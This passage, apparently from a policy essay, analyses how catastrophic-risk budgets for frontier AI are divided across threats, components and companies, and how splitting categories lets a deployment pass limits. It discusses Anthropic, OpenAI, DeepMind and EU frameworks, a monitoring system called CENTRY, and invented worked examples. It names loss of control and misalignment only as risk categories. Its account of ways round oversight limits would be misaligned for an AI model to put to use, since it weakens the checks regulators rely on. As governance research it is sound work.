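A developer may find that one threat poses less risk than planned and another poses more. Suppose it started with the least-cost shares and then showed that the risk is at most 0.004% from biological weapons, 0.03% from cyberattacks and 0.066% from loss of control. These bounds add up to exactly 0.1%, but the bound for loss of control is 0.006 percentage points above its share, while the bound for biological weapons is below its share by the same amount.

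The "globally at least equivalent" principle could support the transfer, because one risk is lower by as much as the other is higher, but only if every catastrophe counts the same. In the example, moving 0.006 points from biological weapons to loss of control adds nine expected deaths. If the transfer were weighted by severity, those 0.006 points would become only 0.0015 points for loss of control, and the deployment would fail.

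Developers and regulators should agree on the exchange rate and on a cap for each share after transfers before any results are available. Otherwise, the developer can choose whichever measure of equivalence allows the deployment. The bound that supplies the spare budget needs at least as much scrutiny as the bound that uses it, because a mistake in the supplying bound would make the transfer unsafe.

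### Budgets for datasets, hardware and models

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a system that would monitor an AI system after deployment and intervene when its risk rises. They define risk as expected harm and divide the total risk budget among the dataset, the hardware and the model.

This gives two possible tests, which can disagree. In this invented example, the deployment passes the test on the total but fails the test on each component:

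| Component | Budget | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 3 | 4 |
| Hardware | 2 | 1 |
| Model | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 6 |

Banerjee and Raju note that unused budget in one component can offset an excess in another when only the total counts. Their system is designed to meet a stricter condition, that every component stays within its own budget.

The paper's worked example, which also uses invented numbers, concerns an assistant that gives clinicians information about medications. The assistant gives an unusually confident answer, with no citation, to a question about combining two drugs. The monitoring system then rates the dataset at 0.977, far above its threshold of 0.3, and the hardware and model at 0.011 and 0.036, both well below their thresholds of 0.2. The low ratings don't offset the high one, so the system disables an unreliable source and requires two approved sources to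 agree before the assistant may give a confident answer.

CENTRY has a second kind of budget, for the chance that any component exceeds its limit during a future period. Banerjee and Raju use the union bound to divide this budget among the components and time steps, much as Ono and Williams divide the chance of a crash. With a 5% budget, three components and ten steps, equal division gives each of the 30 combinations about 0.17%. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that this division is simple but may be inefficient.

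Equal shares can also become impossible to meet, because each estimated probability must be below its share by at least the possible error in the estimate. If the estimates could be too low by 0.2 percentage points, no plan could meet a share of 0.17%. Hourly monitoring for a year would create 26,280 shares of about 0.0002% each, and it would be very hard to show that the estimates were that accurate.

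A budget for components can't replace a budget for threats. A developer can assign each route to catastrophe to one threat, but a single route may depend on all three components. For example, a biological attack might require dangerous training data, a capable model and enough computing power. If the expected harm from that attack is 6, removing either the data or the model might eliminate all of it. Attributing 6 to each would give a total of 12, and attributing 3 to each would be arbitrary.

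Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that their division is approximate and doesn't show what caused the harm. To guarantee that the total risk stays within budget, a developer would have to add an allowance for any harm the three figures don't cover. The components account for human oversight and the setting in which people use the system only indirectly, though Banerjee and Raju suggest that developers could add both. They have not yet tested CENTRY on a real AI system.

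Component estimates could still help a developer decide where to intervene. Removing a dangerous dataset might lower the risks from both biological weapons and cyberattacks, and a developer that looked at each threat separately might undervalue this step. After removing the dataset, the developer would recalculate the bound for each threat and compare the new sum with the budget.

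## Company and legal thresholds set one category at a time

Banerjee and Raju's stricter condition, that every component stays within its own limit, resembles the way AI companies already judge their models. The companies sort catastrophic risk into categories, set a threshold for each, and attach safeguards to that threshold. They start with the categories, whereas Banerjee and Raju start with a total acceptable risk and divide it.

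### Three company frameworks

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December. It has four capability thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own planned safeguards and a standard it recommends for the whole industry. For the less advanced weapons threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". The policy gives no figure for "significantly".

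Anthropic's policy requires its regular risk reports to assess overall risk as well as each threat. It covers the overall assessment in one sentence and doesn't explain how to derive it from the separate ones. Anthropic then has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. This judgment covers overall risk but has no fixed budget, because the acceptable risk can rise with the expected benefits.

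Anthropic does add risks within one category. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on LessWrong, explains that the August 2026 report divides the expected harm from misalignment into three parts:

total = harm through the eight listed pathways + harm through any other pathway + harm from misalignment that someone engineered on purpose

The first two parts cover misalignment that nobody intended. Mowshowitz accepts the underlying sum as an accounting identity but doesn't know how anyone would calculate or use it. Anthropic rates the parts in words, so nobody can calculate the total. The formula covers only misalignment, not biological weapons or automated research.

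OpenAI's April 2025 framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Each category has a "High" and a "Critical" capability level, with stronger safeguards at Critical. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds it unclear what probability of such harm OpenAI would accept.

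Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses "critical capability levels", which it associates with a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining those terms. It covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated research, and adds exploratory levels for misalignment. The company sets no acceptance criteria for the misalignment levels because they are exploratory, so a total of the risk it accepts across categories would leave out misalignment.

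None of these versions includes a total, a maximum probability of catastrophe, or a rule for combining categories. This is consistent with Ziosi and colleagues' broader finding about developers' frameworks. The frameworks also differ in which threats they include. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both track cyberattacks, but Anthropic left them out of the main threats in its August report, a choice Mowshowitz calls odd. Adding up the risks in a company's categories would omit any danger the company doesn't track.

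### How companies scored on risk tolerance

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI scored twelve companies on 65 criteria. The scores for setting a risk tolerance were among the lowest. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and the other nine generally scored below 10%.

Most companies did better when SaferAI asked only for a description in words. Meta scored 75% on that criterion for naming the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each domain. xAI scored 50% for a misuse threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, though it set no tolerance for loss of control. Google DeepMind scored 10%.

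No company stated a risk tolerance that combined probability with severity. Meta, OpenAI and Magic, a smaller developer, each scored 10% on that criterion for partial steps, such as defining severe harm in numbers. Almost no company described seeking outside advice or public input on how much risk to accept.

The scores measure written commitments, so a company with good internal practices but a vague document would do badly. They are also partly out of date, because SaferAI assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy and the company rewrote it in February 2026. The new version still has no numerical tolerance.

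SaferAI's criterion requires a maximum acceptable risk for each domain, but not a total across domains. A company with five domains could therefore earn full marks by setting a clear limit for each, without adding them up.

California's SB-53 gives these frameworks legal force: a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. But the law doesn't add a limit on total risk, so a developer can be fined for exceeding one only if its framework includes it.

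### The EU Code of Practice

Developers can sign the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to demonstrate that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks.

For each of the four risks, the developer defines measurable "tiers", based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. For other risks, the developer may use a different kind of acceptance criterion if tiers aren't suitable. The developer then decides whether each risk is acceptable and whether the "overall systemic risk" is too, and must justify both conclusions. It may proceed only if the risks are acceptable.

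The Code therefore requires developers to decide whether the overall risk is acceptable, but it sets no maximum probability and gives no formula for deciding. Developers may express their estimates in words, a matrix of likelihood and severity, or numbers. A developer could argue that the overall risk is acceptable because each separate risk is, the same inference that Balesni and colleagues made about scheming. But developers must justify their conclusion, which gives the EU's AI Office a reason to ask why acceptable separate risks make the overall risk acceptable.

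The developer must also include a safety margin to allow for later improvements in the model's abilities, tests that miss some of what it can do, and safeguards that people get around. These are good reasons to be cautious about each estimate, but a margin on every risk does not limit the number of risks.

The Code lists compounding or cascading effects as one of the characteristics that can make a risk systemic. But it has no rule for assigning a harm to a category when the harm begins in one and ends in another, such as when a cyberattack steals a model's weights and leads to a loss of control.

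### Passing by splitting

When each category of threat has its own limit, a developer can meet the limits by dividing a category into smaller ones. Suppose a regulator allows each threat a probability of catastrophe of up to 0.05% a year. A developer estimates the risk from biological weapons at 0.08%, so the deployment exceeds the limit. The developer then divides the threat by type of attacker: 0.03% from individuals, 0.03% from organized groups and 0.02% from states. Each part is now within the limit, although the total risk to the public is still 0.08%.

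With a fixed limit on each part, a developer can get any threat through by dividing it finely enough. A threat with risk r, cut into m equal parts, passes a limit of L whenever

r / m ≤ L

A threat with a 1% risk would pass the 0.05% limit if it were split into 20 equal parts. A safety margin only raises the number of parts needed to pass. If the regulator halved the limit to 0.025% as a precaution, the two parts at 0.03% would fail, but four parts at 0.02% would pass.

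People can count the threats in the same report differently in good faith. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* counts three threats in Anthropic's August report, while rud.is' blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) counts four, because only the second separates chemical weapons from biological weapons. If each threat were allowed a risk of 0.05%, the permitted total would be 0.15% under the first count and 0.20% under the second.

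The same division can happen across releases or across companies.

| Divided by | The parts | Who would have to add them |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Individuals 0.03%, groups 0.03%, states 0.02% | Someone reviewing the whole threat |
| Release | First model adds 0.03%, second 0.03%, third 0.02% | Someone comparing the newest model with a fixed starting point |
| Developer | Company A 0.03%, company B 0.03%, company C 0.02% | A regulator with comparable figures from every company |

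In the second row, one large release that added 0.08% would have failed. The company instead reaches the same capability level in three steps and compares each model only with the one before.

Anthropic's reporting schedule gives some protection against this. Each risk report covers all the models the company has released to the public, and a new report is due every three to six months, even if the changes are small. Between reports, a public release triggers a separate analysis only if the model is significantly more capable than every model Anthropic has already analyzed, so several modest releases might not trigger one.

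Anthropic's October 2024 policy required the company to repeat its full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the resources behind a model that also counts gains in efficiency, or after six months of accumulated improvements. Developers can't avoid a cumulative trigger like this by taking smaller steps, provided they measure changes from the last full assessment and not from the last release.

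In the third row, nobody has divided a risk budget. Three companies have each built a system that is within the limit. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are adequate. These third parties would still need to add the risks together, because if they judged each company's argument separately, they could approve all three even if the combined risk was too high.

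### Splitting for analysis

Developers often have good reasons to divide a threat. Anthropic's first weapons threshold concerns models that could help people with basic technical training produce known kinds of weapons. The second concerns models that could help well-funded teams develop new kinds. A filter that stops a student may not stop a team with millions of dollars, so the second threshold calls for stronger safeguards and better security for the model's weights. A single estimate for both groups would not show that they require different safeguards.

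The division is a problem only when it changes the verdict. An evaluator can test for this by recombining the parts and applying the limit to the whole. In the example, each part passes but the whole fails, so the outcome depends on the level of detail. The same problem could arise under Anthropic's two weapons thresholds, which set the limit in words. The recommended standard for each is that attackers do not become "significantly" more likely to cause a catastrophe, but two increases that are each insignificant could be significant together.

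One remedy is to divide the limit whenever the developer divides the threat. If the 0.05% limit for biological weapons were split into 0.02% for individuals, 0.02% for groups and 0.01% for states, all three parts in the example would fail. The developer could still analyze each kind of attacker separately and move some of the limit from one to another, but it would gain nothing from adding more parts.

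### When only one pathway is over the limit

A developer can truthfully report that only one pathway exceeds the threshold even when the other pathways make up most of the total risk. Suppose it has 41 pathways and a limit of 0.05% for each. One pathway carries a 0.06% risk and the other 40 carry 0.01% each. The total is 0.46%, and the pathway over the limit contributes 13% of it.

The developer adds safeguards that bring that pathway down to 0.04%. Every pathway now passes, but the total has fallen only from 0.46% to 0.44%. The developer has worked on the largest single risk, which is sensible if it can fix only one thing. But the threshold gives no reason to look at the other 40, even though a cheap measure that halved all of them would have removed ten times as much risk.

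Verbal ratings can hide increases in risk in the same way. When Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August, it also raised its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its filters, according to rud.is. The Next Web reported the scale of the gap in the headline *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Two of the four threats became more serious, yet neither rating rose above "low". Both increases would be tolerable under separate limits for each category, but a limit on total risk would count them together.

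Category thresholds also miss pathways that nobody has listed. Anthropic argues that harm outside its eight misalignment pathways is low. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes this argument as unsatisfying because it amounts to saying that the company tried its best to think of pathways. The weakness is common across the industry, as SaferAI gave every company between 0% and 10% for processes to identify new kinds of risk. Unlike a set of category thresholds, a budget can at least include an allowance for unlisted threats, the u in the budget condition.

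### The rule for cars

Automotive engineers have faced the problem of dividing acceptable risk when applying ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. They rate each dangerous event by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the event could cause harm, and how easily the driver or others could avoid it. The ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. Events below level A need only ordinary quality management.

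Splitting affects only the second rating. A situation that takes up more than 10% of driving time falls in the highest exposure class, and one that takes up 1% to 10% falls in the next. Suppose a brake fault could kill people on wet roads, drivers could not avoid the crash, and cars spend 12% of their time on wet roads (an invented figure). The fault gets level D. If engineers instead list heavy rain, light rain and roads still wet after rain as separate situations, each taking up 4% of driving time, the fault gets level C in each. The engineers can then develop the brakes less rigorously, even though the brakes are no safer.

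ISO 26262 requires engineers to make sure that the detail of their list does not inappropriately lower the integrity level. A note in the standard says that a detailed list can make severity and controllability easier to rate, and suggests combining similar situations to avoid the problem. The engineers have to combine the situations before rating them, because if they rated the three wet-road situations separately and then took the highest result, they would still get C.

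An AI evaluator could apply the same rule to attackers, uses and releases. The developer could estimate the risk for as many parts as it liked, but would have to combine similar parts before comparing them with a threshold. Deciding which parts are similar can be difficult. Three kinds of wet road obviously belong together, but it is less clear whether a state weapons program and a lone attacker do, because they use different methods and face different safeguards, even if both could cause the same epidemic.

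### Fixed lists, a cap on the sum and reviewers who can merge

A regulator could remove much of the discretion by fixing the categories before developers have any results. The EU Code partly does this with its four named risks. A fixed list would eventually need revision, since new threats appear and old definitions turn out to be poor. Between April and July 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research twice and its threshold for novel weapons once. The company gives reasons for the changes, but Mowshowitz worries that the new weapons definition is based only on whether a model can replace scarce human experts, and so could leave out other routes to the same weapon.

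Mowshowitz also expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, its developer would change the threshold or find another way around it. A regulator could delay any changes to the list until the next assessment, and require the developer to report the current model's results under both the old and new definitions. If the verdicts differed, everyone could see that the change in definition caused the difference.

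A cap on the sum deals with splitting more directly. If the three biological threats must stay below 0.05% together, dividing them further doesn't help the developer meet the cap, because their risks of 0.03%, 0.03% and 0.02% still add up to 0.08%. The sum can overstate the risk if the parts overlap, but a sum of sound upper bounds can't understate it unless the developer leaves something out. But the cap requires a probability for every part, and the company frameworks don't provide them.

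Where there are no probabilities, outside reviewers could have the power to merge threats. They would need a stated test, because otherwise they could combine unrelated risks until any system failed. For example, two unrelated threats at 0.03% each would pass separately but fail if merged. A reasonable test would allow merging when the threats lead to the same kind of harm, unless the developer can show why they deserve separate limits.

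Current review arrangements make merging difficult. Anthropic's July policy lets the company give different sections of a risk report to different outside reviewers, as long as each section gets at least one. METR has reviewed the sections on misalignment and automated research separately. A reviewer who has seen only one section can't judge whether the combined risk is too high, although the policy calls for outside reviews to address the overall level of risk. Specialists are probably better judges of their own subjects, but Anthropic could solve this problem by giving at least one reviewer the whole report and asking specifically about the total risk.

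### Why keep separate limits at all

Separate limits let the team assessing biological weapons risk start from its own threshold without waiting for the cyber team to finish. The British aviation authority moved to fixed shares for Concorde for the same reason. Separate limits also make someone responsible for meeting the limit in each category, and they prevent a developer from using good results on cyberattacks to excuse poor protection against a pandemic, as it could if only the total counted.

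Capability thresholds are also easier to check than probabilities. Testers can observe whether a model completes a simulated attack, but not whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.03%. Google DeepMind chose not to attach acceptance criteria to its exploratory misalignment levels, which leaves a gap, but a made-up figure would only have hidden it. A developer required to produce a total might fill the hardest categories with whatever numbers gave an acceptable total.

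These arguments support limits on categories, but they don't justify leaving out the total. If a regulator fixed four categories, gave each a limit of 0.02%, and kept 0.02% for everything else, meeting the limits would keep the total risk within a budget of 0.1%, provided that the last 0.02% was enough to cover the remaining threats. Present frameworks don't guarantee this because their limits have no probabilities and their lists of categories can change. A company could start by publishing the sum of its estimates for the categories where it has usable ones, and naming the categories it left out.
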